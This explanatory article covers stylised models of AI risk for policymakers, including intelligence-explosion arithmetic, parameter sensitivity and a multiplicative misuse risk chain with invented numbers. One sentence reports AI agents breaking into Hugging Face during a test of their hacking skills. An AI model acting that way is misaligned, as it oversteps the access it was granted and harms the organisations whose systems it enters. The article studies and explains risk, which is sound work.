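# Communicating simple stylised models of AI risk to policymakers

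## What a stylised model is and why policymakers are shown one

A stylised model describes a process using a few quantities and explicit rules for how they change, deliberately leaving out most of the detail. Researchers who study the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) show such models to ministers, legislators and officials, usually to argue either that AI progress could speed itself up or that AI could help someone carry out an attack. They often add that the model illustrates a possibility and does not forecast it. This warning is needed because the same arithmetic can be used to make quite different kinds of claim.

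Suppose an AI system can today complete a job that would take a skilled person eight hours, and the length of job it can manage doubles every three months. After t months the length is 8 × 2^(t/3) hours. After two years, or eight doublings, the system can handle jobs of 2,048 hours, roughly a person's working year. The eight hours and the three months are the model's parameters, meaning the numbers the modeller has to supply. The eight hours is invented, but the three months has some basis. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, put the doubling time of a real measure of this kind at about three months since 2024, and roughly seven months before that. If the doubling time were seven months instead of three, the system could handle 86-hour jobs after two years, or about two working weeks.

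Someone might offer this sum as an illustration, which shows how something could happen or what it depends on, but not how likely it is. It might show that steady doubling gets from a day's work to a year's work surprisingly soon, or that the answer depends on the doubling interval. The illustration would still hold if AI progress stopped next month. It fails if the arithmetic is wrong, or if the effect comes from a different feature of the model than the one the author credits. An author can also mislead without stating anything false, by showing a case that hardly any plausible parameters would produce and not saying so.

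The calculation can be read as a conditional projection: if job length starts at eight hours and doubles every three months for two years, it will reach 2,048 hours. If the doubling slows in the second year, the assumption was false, but that does not show the projection was wrong. The World Bank's climate glossary also treats projections as conditional on assumptions that may or may not come true. The error to look for is a result that does not follow from the stated assumptions, or that follows only with the help of an unstated one. This error is unlikely in a simple doubling calculation, but it is easy to make when the author goes on to conclude that AI systems will do year-long research projects. That conclusion requires the measured jobs to resemble research, which the doubling does not guarantee.

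A forecast is a claim about what will happen or how likely it is, and events can confirm or contradict it. The forecast "In two years AI systems will complete year-long jobs" is wrong if they cannot do so by then. If the forecaster gives it a 70 per cent chance, a single miss proves little, and judging the forecaster fairly requires many of their forecasts.

The equation is identical in all three readings, so nobody can tell from it which claim its author is making. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, a glossary from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, a projection becomes a forecast when someone labels it "most likely", even though the model hasn't changed. The same glossary defines a scenario as a coherent, internally consistent and plausible description of a possible future, not a forecast. Yet the IPCC (2007) also observed that some studies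 use "scenario" for their best guess, so the label alone is not enough to rule out a forecast.

### The terms of the debate

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Most of the dispute is about its speed, which people measure in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field for the research organisation RAND, compares two of these measures. The researchers say that language models drafted most of the review's prose and that they checked it themselves. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classifies a takeoff by how long it lasts, with a slow one taking decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The AI researcher Paul Christiano uses economic growth, and calls a takeoff slow if output doubles over four years before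 it ever doubles within one. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, so even a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense would involve very fast economic growth. The two measures can also diverge if abilities leap ahead inside a laboratory before anyone outside is using the systems.

An intelligence explosion is a sharp acceleration of AI progress caused by AI doing AI research. Chan and colleagues define it by pace, with years of advances compressed into months or less. An older definition, which Muehlhauser (2012) adopted in work with Anna Salamon, requires a program to improve itself until it vastly outperforms humans. Progress could meet the first definition but stop before meeting the second.

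Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm. Uplift is how much access to the system raises a person's chance of completing a task. If access raises someone's chance of success from 1% to 3%, the uplift can correctly be described as two percentage points or as a tripling, and a minister is likely to react differently to the two descriptions.

Under deep uncertainty, experts cannot agree on the right model or on probabilities for its inputs. Forecasts of advanced AI are an example. Sarma and colleagues report a 2023 survey in which the median AI researcher expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047, and labour to be fully automated by 2116. A survey one year earlier had given 2060 and 2164. Changing the wording of the question therefore moved the 2023 answer by 69 years, and the forecast for full automation moved by 48 years between the two surveys.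 Sarma and colleagues also note that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions, which suggests that studying the existing evidence further would not lead them to agree.

### The people who see the models

Ministers have to deal with many subjects in a week, and legislators vote on texts that other people mostly wrote. Their staff condense long papers into a page. A department may employ an economist who can check a derivation, but more senior people usually learn about the model from someone's summary. Authors write with this in mind. Chan and colleagues, for example, explain their feedback loop in words and a diagram, and put the equation in the supplementary materials.

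The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, an eight-page booklet for policymakers from 2026, contains a stylised model but no equation. It treats risk as a function of threat (who acts and why), vulnerability (where systems can fail) and consequence (what happens when they do), but never specifies the function. If the three factors multiply, removing any one of them removes the risk, which is not true if they add. The difference is large for a government deciding whether to spend money on catching attackers or on hardening hospitals.

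Policymakers must choose between actions, including waiting. The Federation of American Scientists describes the choice as acting early on incomplete information or waiting for better evidence while the risks keep changing. It suggests that policymakers ask anyone with a proposal what evidence would change their mind, and whether that evidence is likely to arrive before the chance to act has gone. Sarma and colleagues argue that decisionmakers have underused forecasts partly because forecasts do not show how a decision affects the outcome. An official told that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening learns little about whether a given measure would change that chance. Two officials who accept the same forecast may also reasonably make different decisions, because they can differ in their values, what they are able to do and how much risk they will accept.

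It seems to follow that a model for this audience should include some quantity that a government could change. The doubling sum may startle a minister, but it has no such quantity, because nothing in it represents anything a minister does.

### Why AI risk attracts such models

Insurers price fire risk using records of past fires, but there is no such record for AI takeoffs or the worst kinds of misuse that worry researchers, because neither has happened. Some real incidents have occurred, including one described by Chan and colleagues in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, but a handful of incidents is not enough to estimate the rate of catastrophes. Governments also cannot rely on the forecasters with the best record. Some predicted dates for human-level AI have passed and proved wrong, but until it arrives nobody can tell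 which of the remaining forecasts is close. Sarma and colleagues cite an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, in which experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts or from past predictions that had already failed.

Because there is so little to count, people argue from mechanisms that are hard to put into words. Misuse arguments involve multiplication. A person with an even chance at each of five independent steps completes all five about three times in a hundred, which is lower than most people would expect. Takeoff arguments involve feedback, where a small number can have a large effect.

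Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, gives a physical example of this. In December 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago set off the first man-made self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Such a reaction grows if k, the average number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, is above 1, and dies away if k is below 1. Fermi's pile had a k of 1.0006, the neutron level doubled every two minutes, and the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. They had that much time because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons come out late. If k had been 1.0006 without counting the late neutrons, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. The description "each neutron produces slightly more than one successor" is true in both cases. Yudkowsky says that he is not arguing by analogy and that an AI need not behave like uranium. But the example does show that a verbal account of a feedback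 loop can leave out which side of the threshold the process is on and the delay in the loop.

### Good's argument

The first takeoff model was a verbal one by I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computer designs. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser 2012), a timeline of early ideas, finds a forerunner in Turing, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon surpass human powers. It dates Good's first sketch to 1959, but the versions people still quote are from the 1960s.

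*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966) contains the best-known stylised model. Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that left human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

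Good had given a more homely account four years earlier, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962). In Good's account, the hard part is building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with the latent intelligence of a baby would then cost many times more, but going from an ordinary baby to the baby Newton would add only a small percentage. People would then educate the machine, teach it its own construction, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Science would then undergo an "explosive" development, which Good defines in a note as one far faster than any science had ever seen. The relative costs are effectively parameters, because the process would stall if the step from baby to Newton were the expensive one.

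Good also guessed a date, "for what it is worth": 1978. In the later paper he thought it more probable than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but they neither refute nor support his argument, which is conditional on a machine that nobody had built by either date. Anyone who dismisses Good because of the 1978 guess is treating a conditional projection as a forecast, though Good made that mistake easier by printing the two a page apart.

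The trouble with the argument lies in "unquestionably". That a machine can design a better one does not settle how much better, or how soon. Suppose that the first redesign adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on by halves. Every machine designs a better successor, just as Good requires, and the total gain never exceeds 20 points. To get an explosion he needs a further premise, that the gains do not shrink too fast from one round to the next. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, calls a premise of this sort the proportionality thesis: a given increase in a machine's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the machines it can design. Good half saw the gap. He allowed in 1962 that machine intelligence might hit a ceiling, though he thought it "odds on" that there was none, and the volume's editor added a note that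 some problems might hold up even a very good artificial intelligence for a very long time. (The editor's example was psychical research.)

Yudkowsky expresses the missing premise as a number, the return on reinvested intelligence, which he treats as a counterpart to Fermi's k. He describes three cases. If the return is well below one, improvements fizzle out. If it is slightly above one, growth speeds up gradually along with the rest of the economy. If it is far above one, a machine quickly gets far ahead of everyone else. Each case has different implications for policy. He hopes that evidence might show which case is closest to the truth, but he thinks people probably cannot know the date of an intelligence explosion. His approach therefore keeps Good's open question of whether an explosion would happen, without Good's failed forecast of when.

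Later modellers have estimated that number, with wide margins of error, and have taken the results to governments. Sarma and colleagues think a model can improve a decision even if nobody trusts its numbers, as long as officials treat forecasts as "scenario-structuring tools", in the way that defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also present much of the case against using such models. In some of the models they review, modest changes to the inputs shift the projected date by decades, and independent researchers have not systematically tried to reproduce the results.

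The doubling calculation shows roughly where the disagreement lies. Suppose a legislator is considering a reporting law that would take two years to come into force. By then, AI systems would manage two-week jobs under the longer doubling interval and year-long jobs under the shorter one. If she would start drafting now in either case, the model has helped her by showing that the disputed interval doesn't affect her decision. If she would start only in the second case, she at least knows which measurement to ask for. But if she remembers only the figure of 2,048 hours and not the assumption behind it, she might have been better off without the model.

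## How a simple takeoff model works

A simple doubling calculation uses a fixed time between doublings, which the modeller chooses in advance. In a takeoff model, that time depends on how good the AI already is, because better AI does more of the research that produces the next AI. Much of the debate about takeoff is over whether the time between doublings shrinks or grows with each round.

Chan and colleagues use about the simplest takeoff model that still contains a feedback loop. It has one equation, from the economics of innovation, and two numbers that matter.

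### From the equation to the threshold

The equation is

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, and dA/dt is how fast that quality rises. E is effective research labour, the total research work that people and AI systems do. The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much extra researchers speed up progress. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress in a month. If λ is 0.5, they make only about 1.4 times as much, because some of them repeat each other's work or wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly improvements become harder to find.

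The effect of β is easier to see after dividing both sides by A, which turns the speed into a growth rate:

(dA/dt)/A = E^λ × A^(−β)

With β at 1 and a fixed staff, the growth rate halves every time software quality doubles. Something like this has happened in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, where maintaining the same rate of progress has taken far more research labour over time.

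Chan and colleagues then suppose that AI does all the research, and write E = kA, where k is a fixed number, so doubling software quality (A) doubles research labour (E). They justify this step in two ways. If doubling software quality means that the same AI runs on half the computing power, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, and the equation is nearly true by definition. But better software may instead mean that a fixed stock of chips can train a more capable AI, which gives the laboratory better researchers rather than more of them. They therefore need to assume how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth, and they make this number proportional to software quality, which they admit is open to question.

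Putting kA in place of E gives

dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), and so (dA/dt)/A = c × A^(λ−β)

where c is another fixed number (k^λ). Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, because there are more researchers, and divides it by 2^β, because the remaining problems are harder. If λ is larger than β, the next doubling comes sooner than the last. Chan and colleagues write r for λ/β, the returns to research effort, so the condition for acceleration is that r is above 1. At exactly 1 progress keeps its pace, and below 1 it fades. The number r also answers a question an official could put to a laboratory: when research effort doubles, how many times does software quality double? It does the job that k did in Fermi's pile, and like k it gives the side of the threshold without giving the speed.

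### Seventeen months to a tenfold pace

To calculate a speed, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, averages of estimates for three subfields of AI research, so λ − β is 0.39. Each doubling of A then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so each doubling takes about 76 per cent as long as the one before. For the first doubling they use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how long software improvements now take to halve the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability. The growth rate reaches ten times its starting value after about 8.5 doublings. They round this up to nine and add the lengths: 4.5 months, then 3.4, then 2.6, down to about two weeks. The total is about 17 months, and from then on a year's progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

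Changing the inputs to see how far the result moves (a sensitivity analysis) takes a minute with a pocket calculator.

| λ − β | Length of each doubling | Time until the pace is ten times today's |
|---|---|---|
| 0.39 | 76% of the one before | about 17 months |
| 0.2 | 87% of the one before | about 31 months |
| 0 | the same every time | never |
| −0.2 | 15% longer than the one before | never; the pace halves in about 30 months |

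Lowering λ from 1.40 to 1.21 is enough to move from the top row to the next. Lowering it to 0.81 reaches the bottom row, where software still improves 32-fold in those 30 months, though progress slows throughout. The total time is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. If software efficiency triples each year, an estimate other modellers use, the first doubling takes 7.6 months and the tenfold pace arrives after about 29 months.

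Most of the acceleration in the 17-month case comes late. A year after full automation, software has doubled about 3.7 times, compared with 2.7 times at today's pace. An official looking at that year's figures would see progress somewhat ahead of trend, but five months later it would be ten times as fast as today. If the calculation continues, the doublings become so short that infinitely many fit into 19 months. Whenever λ exceeds β, progress reaches the tenfold pace nine tenths of the way to that point, so the 17-month figure falls shortly before the model breaks down.

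The calculation's λ of 1.40, which means that doubling the researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, looks odd beside other work. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) describes λ as at most 1 because it is supposed to capture duplicated effort, which Chan and colleagues also list among the frictions. The same r can go with quite different speeds. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.43, r is still about 1.4, but the tenfold pace takes three years to reach.

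The other oddity is that progress does not suddenly speed up on the day AI takes over the research. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, as it does now, although the laboratory has presumably just gained an enormous new workforce. This makes the calculation cautious, but it is hard to say whether this outweighs the generous value of λ.

(Readers who compare the papers should know that Ord uses the letter r for the exponent 1 + λ − β. Both versions cross 1 at the same point. With these parameters they even come out at nearly the same value, 1.39, but only because β happens to be close to 1.)

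### The evidence for r

The estimates of r for the three subfields come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's 2025 article, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The 90 per cent credible intervals run from about 0.73 to 2.09 for one subfield, from 0.38 to 2.71 for another, and from 1.07 to 3.21 for the third. Each interval has a 90 per cent probability of containing the true value, provided the statistical model is right. Two of the three include values below 1, where the loop fades. Given the model, the data therefore favour acceleration after full automation but do not come close to establishing it.

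The proviso matters a lot because Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who had published papers in a subfield. If a neighbouring field contributed ideas and grew at a different rate, the count gives the wrong answer. All three estimates use this method, so they could all be wrong in the same direction.

The period they studied is also a problem, because computing power grew very fast over those years and some software improvements bring large gains only at large scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, helps much more when there is a lot of computing power for training. An estimate that credits the whole gain to researchers will be too high for the equation, which assumes a fixed stock of chips. There are also reasons to think r is higher than the estimates. Most of them leave out improvements made after the main training run, such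 as fine-tuning and better tools. And if no number of mediocre researchers can replace one genius, a more capable AI may be worth more than the proportional rule allows.

### A workforce in the millions

Chan and colleagues estimate that a single leading company could already run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, if it had expert-level AI that cost no more to run than today's systems. AI systems read and write in tokens, which are fragments of words, and OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, which Chan and colleagues treat as one researcher's working day. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers. Allowing for the tokens per day being ten times too high or too low, they give a range of 2 million to 200 million.

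This arithmetic accounts for the AI's ability only by assuming that an expert-level system will use as many tokens a day, at the same cost, as the systems that were tested on the benchmark. If expert work took a thousand times as much computing power, the result would be 20,000 instead of 20 million. The calculation also assumes that the company uses all of its capacity for research and none for customers. It does support a weaker claim fairly well, that if AI reaches expert ability at anything like present running costs, expert-level systems will far outnumber the few thousand researchers such companies employ.

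Putting this workforce into the equation would be a mistake, because the result is implausible. If a company with 2,000 researchers gained 2 million, a thousandfold increase in labour, then with λ at 1.40 progress would immediately become about 16,000 times as fast. Chan and colleagues point out that economists have tested equations of this kind only against growth of a few per cent a year, and that the equations may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

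### What the equation leaves out

The simple model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments. Researchers test ideas by training models, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used a tenth of its research computing on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A million artificial researchers would have to share the same supply of chips. How much this would slow them depends on the size of the experiments they need. If a small experiment shows what will work in a large model, choosing experiments more cleverly can make up for scarce chips. If an idea needs testing at nearly full scale, the chips allow only so many tests a year. More efficient software does not help in that case, because it makes full-scale models bigger in the same proportion as it reduces the computing needed for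 a test of a given size.

In the second case, Chan and colleagues say, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion. They refer to work by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who tried to measure how far researchers can substitute for computing power. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, describe those findings as inconclusive. This open question is probably the most serious gap in the model, because one plausible answer would rule out the whole mechanism.

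Training data may run short as well. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to sustain even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, companies have avoided this problem by letting models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed, which works because a computer can check the answers. Many tasks in AI research can be checked the same way. In biology, the check may be a slow and noisy laboratory experiment, so the software in the equation could improve quickly while other abilities lag.

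Tasks that AI cannot yet do can also stall the loop. Suppose that training a model involves two necessary steps which use equal amounts of computing power, and that AI becomes very good at improving one of them. Even if that step no longer needs any computing power, the total only halves, because the other step needs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. The loop accelerates, uses up the gains from the step that AI can improve, and stalls until AI learns to improve the other. A low ceiling on improvement has the same effect. For example, a program that already uses half of what a chip can do will never get more than twice as fast on that chip.

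Feedback between sectors has the opposite effect. Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Tom Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) give a general theory of this feedback in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, and Cunningham and colleagues build on it. As an invented example, suppose a 1 per cent improvement in software speeds up software research by 0.6 per cent, and a 1 per cent improvement in hardware speeds it up by another 0.5 per cent. Suppose hardware research responds in the same way. Growth in either sector alone would fade, because 0.6 is below 1. But when both improve by 1 per cent, research in each speeds up by 1.1 per cent, so growth accelerates. With more sectors, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the table of these numbers exceeds 1. This eigenvalue is roughly the factor by which the whole system feeds back on itself.

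Chan and colleagues cite the same theory to support the claim that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could trigger an explosion even if some tasks are hard to automate. Revenue can also create a feedback loop, in which better AI earns money that buys chips for training still better AI. Cunningham and colleagues think this is already happening inside AI companies, although they expect such economic loops to be slower than the software loop.

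The hardest omission to fix is a measure of A, because nobody knows how to put software quality on a single scale. Existing estimates of r use the efficiency of training, but the number of artificial researchers depends most directly on the efficiency of running them, and research may have different returns for each. Even the shape of the progress curve can depend on the units. For example, chess programs have improved at a steady rate in Elo ratings, which measure playing strength. But Elo is a logarithmic scale, and Ord points out that the same programs have improved exponentially when measured by their odds of beating a fixed opponent.

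The choice of scale also matters to policymakers because a tenfold pace in this model means that A grows ten times as fast. It does not imply ten times as many new medicines or ten times the economic growth. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output, and show that the narrow abilities can accelerate without the broad ones.

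### Training runs and infinite progress

In the equation, an improvement helps with research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, as Chan and colleagues note, it often has to wait for the next training run, which can take three months or more. In their calculation, the third doubling takes 2.6 months, already less than one such run, and the ninth takes two weeks. But one run might deliver several doublings, and engineers can improve a model after its main training or use efficiency gains to shorten the runs. Nobody knows how much these methods can offset the delay.

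Ord's analysis centres on this delay. He calls the time needed to go once round the loop the generation time. If it never falls below three months, at most four rounds fit in a year, and four finite gains have a finite total, however large each one is. For progress to become infinite by some date, infinitely many rounds must fit in before it, so the generation time has to shrink towards zero quickly enough. Rounds of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on take one year in total. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on also shrink towards zero, but their total grows without limit, so progress never becomes infinite. If the rounds shorten quickly enough, the size of each gain hardly matters, and adding the same fixed amount every time is enough to make progress infinite.

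He thinks it highly unlikely that generation times can get close to zero. Designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines takes decades, and designing a better training process takes months. Some changes to the software around a model take seconds, but he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else changes. He finds it plausible that growth will start out exponential, at the speed of human research. It would then accelerate as AI shortens each generation, settle into a much faster exponential once generations can get no shorter, and flatten out near some ceiling.

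Few modellers will object to giving up the prediction of infinite growth. Ord says he is not sure that anyone in the field believes it, and Chan and colleagues state that real constraints make it impossible. Some problems have to be solved in order, and hardware speed is limited. Ord's argument does change what can be inferred from early measurements. If growth were 10 per cent one month, 20 the next and 30 the month after, and the pattern continued, it would never become infinite, even though the early figures suggest it would. Whether growth becomes infinite depends on the whole future course of the loop, so measurements over a short period can neither confirm nor exclude it. Ord suggests that governments might require leading companies to report their generation times, which the single equation does not contain.

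He thinks none of this makes the process safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast and the curve kept its ordinary shape, a decade of progress would arrive every year. But according to Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2026, he thinks such feedback probably won't cause an intelligence explosion.

### A ceiling, a jump and a range of guesses

Tom Davidson's much larger Full Takeoff Model, built in 2023, was one of the first formal models of takeoff. It covered hardware research, rising spending on chips and the gradual automation of research, and came with an online tool that let readers change the inputs. Some later work by Davidson and others developed the general theory of sectors, and some looked more closely at software alone.

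Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses a core equation of the same form as the one in Chan and colleagues, with three additions. First, research needs computing power as well as labour, and because the stock of chips stays fixed, extra labour has less effect. Second, progress speeds up abruptly when AI takes over the research. Third, software has a ceiling, and r falls by an equal amount with every doubling of software until it reaches zero there, so progress eventually slows and stops in every run of the model.

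Because nobody knows the parameters, Davidson and Houlden give each of them a range.

| Parameter | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in the pace of software progress at full automation | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research effort, r | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the ceiling, in years of recent AI progress | 6 | 11 | 16 |
| Exponent on extra parallel labour | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

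They then run a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each parameter from its range, calculates the resulting course of progress, and repeats this many times. In about 60 per cent of the runs, at least three years of AI progress happen within one year, and in about 20 per cent, at least ten years do. In about 40 per cent, at least three years of progress happen within four months, and in about 10 per cent, at least ten years do. A year of progress here means a year at the recent rate, with half coming from software and half from more chips. Because the model assumes no new chips, three years of progress require six years of software progress.

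These percentages apply only after AI has replaced each human researcher at a company with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast, and they assume that nobody pauses for safety tests or legal advice. They also depend directly on the chosen ranges. Forethought puts the chance that progress accelerates after the jump at about 60 per cent because it uses a range of 0.4 to 3.6, in which equal ratios are equally likely and 58 per cent of the probability lies above 1. With a range of 0.3 to 2.7, the figure would be 45 per cent.

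Forethought explains how Davidson and Houlden reached their median of 1.2 for r. They start with an estimate of 1.4 from image-recognition research and double it to 2.8, because training gains make AI more capable as well as cheaper. They raise it to 4 to account for improvements made after training, then cut it to 3 because computing power for experiments will stop growing, and to 1.7 because researchers will no longer have ever larger machines on which to find easy gains. They make the final cut, to 1.2, because the ceiling will be closer by 2030. Each step has a reason, but several of the sizes are guesses, and the result is close to the threshold. Without the first doubling, the same steps would give 0.6, and the median run would slow down from the start.

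With r at 1.2, the feedback is rather weak. Each doubling takes about 97 per cent as long as the one before, and r drops below 1 after a sixth of the distance to the ceiling. The headline result depends mostly on the initial eightfold jump in the speed of software progress. Even without further acceleration, that speed produces eight years of software progress in a year, or four years of overall progress by Forethought's count. A critic who doubts the headline result should therefore probably begin with the jump. Davidson and Houlden based it on a survey of five researchers, interviews by the team behind the *AI 2027* scenario, and a simple economic model. The estimates mostly fell between 5 and 28 times, and the pair chose a lower median to be cautious.

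In this model, progress is dramatic in the first year after automation and slows later, while in the 17-month calculation the first year looks almost normal and the dramatic progress comes afterwards. A government that expected an almost normal first year would have very little time to notice if progress followed this model instead.

### Whether the loop sustains itself today

All these calculations begin after full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the loop is now, while people still do much of the research. They look for self-sustaining acceleration, in which progress would keep speeding up even if companies added no more people or chips. Chan and colleagues consider this necessary for a software-driven intelligence explosion.

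The test multiplies three quantities: the return to research (the same quantity as r), the increase in research effort when AI becomes more capable, and the increase in capability when algorithms become more efficient. If the product exceeds 1, the acceleration sustains itself. Chan and colleagues' model is the special case in which research effort doubles whenever software quality doubles, so the product equals r.

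Cunningham and colleagues estimate r by comparing growth in the efficiency of algorithms with growth in research staff and computing power for experiments. All of these roughly triple each year, so r is about 1, lower than any of the central estimates that Chan and colleagues cite. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Doubling the efficiency of algorithms adds about 4.5 points on this index. For research effort to double as well, each point would have to raise it by about 15 per cent. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that each point has raised it by about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so doubling efficiency increases research effort by only about half. By this estimate, the feedback loop is too weak to sustain itself, though Cunningham and colleagues think it has been getting stronger.

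The gap between 9 and 15 per cent makes the finding look more solid than it is. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, including one of tenfold a year that covers every kind of software improvement. With that estimate, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold about 7 per cent, so the loop would already be sustaining itself. The 9 per cent is also uncertain, because it relies on people's reports of their own productivity. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests advanced AI systems, two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

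Some of the missing numbers are in company accounts. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much laboratories spend on running AI systems to do research, but they cite OpenAI's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. If that share is now substantial, research effort has been growing much faster than they assumed, so r is lower than 1 and the threshold is above 15 per cent. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and AI labour.

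## How a simple misuse model works

A takeoff model feeds the result of each round into the next. The usual model of misuse has no such loop. It takes the number of people who would attempt some harm and multiplies it by their chance of getting past each stage on the way:

expected successes = N × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₖ

N is the number of people who attempt the attack in a given period, such as a year. The attack has k stages, and each p is the chance that someone who has reached a stage gets past it. The chances multiply because an attacker who fails at one stage fails altogether.

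Later writers on biological risk have built on the version of the model that Sandberg and Nelson (2020) call a risk chain in *Who Should We Fear More*. An analyst could use the same arithmetic for fraud or for attacks on computer networks.

### An invented attack in three stages

All the numbers here are invented. Suppose 1,000 people a year attempt an attack that has three stages, and one in ten of the people who reach each stage gets past it. Then 100 people get past the first stage, ten get past the second and one gets past the third, so the model gives one successful attack a year.

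Now suppose an AI system multiplies the attackers' chance of passing each stage by 1.4, from 10% to 14%. The number of successful attacks rises by a factor of 1.4 × 1.4 × 1.4, to about 2.7, so an uplift that sounds modest at each stage nearly triples the total.

The result is very different if one of the three stages is much harder, with a 0.1% chance of success, and AI does not help with it. Without AI, the expected number of successes is then 0.01 a year, or one in a hundred years. With AI helping at the other two stages, it is about 0.02 a year, or one in fifty years.

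| Version of the example | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|
| Three stages at 10% | 1 |
| Uplift of 1.4 at all three stages | 2.7 |
| One stage at 0.1%, no uplift | 0.01 |
| One stage at 0.1%, uplift of 1.4 at the other two | 0.02 |
| Uplift of 1.4 at all three stages, and 3,000 people try | 8.2 |

In the fourth row, AI nearly doubles the number of attacks, which adds about one a century. N and the hard stage cancel out of the ratio, so a researcher can estimate how much AI multiplies the risk without knowing the original risk. But a government deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk needs to know both the multiplier and the original risk.

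The expected number of successes is an average. If it is one a year and attackers succeed or fail independently, the chance of at least one success in any particular year is about 63%. If it is 2.7, the chance is about 94%.

Multiplying the success rate by a fixed uplift also stops making sense for easy stages. If 80% of people already get past a stage, AI cannot raise that by a factor of 1.4, because the result would be 112%. An uplift measured on a hard task may therefore not carry over to an easy one.

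Unlike the doubling sum, this model contains quantities that a government could change. Halving any one of the chances halves the result, whether that chance started at 80% or at 0.1%, so it makes sense to intervene where halving is cheapest. In the example with uplift everywhere, cutting one stage from 14% to about 5% brings the total back to one. *Anticipating Biological Risk*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), uses a chain in this way without numbers. It sets out the steps that lead to harm so that policymakers can assemble measures for different steps.

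### Weak attackers, strong attackers and the hardest stage

Everyone in the invented example is equally capable, but in Sandberg and Nelson's model, an attacker's chance of passing a step rises with their power, along an S-shaped curve. Power follows a power law, so there are many weak actors and very few strong ones. Sandberg and Nelson wanted to know which group was more likely to be the source of an attack.

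The answer depends on the number of steps. Suppose there are 10,000 weak attackers, who each have a 10% chance of passing any given step, and ten strong ones, who each have a 90% chance.

| Number of steps | Expected successes, weak attackers | Expected successes, strong attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 8.1 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.3 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 5.9 |

Each extra step cuts the weak group's share of successful attacks, relative to the strong group's, by a factor of nine. With five steps the culprit is almost certainly one of the ten strong actors, and with two it is almost certainly one of the 10,000 weak ones. *Who Should We Fear More* reports the same pattern in its abstract, where a successful attacker would probably be a powerful one, but weaker actors quickly overtake powerful ones as the number of steps falls. An AI system that performs a whole step for its user could therefore matter more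 than one that makes every step slightly easier, because it would change who the likely attackers are.

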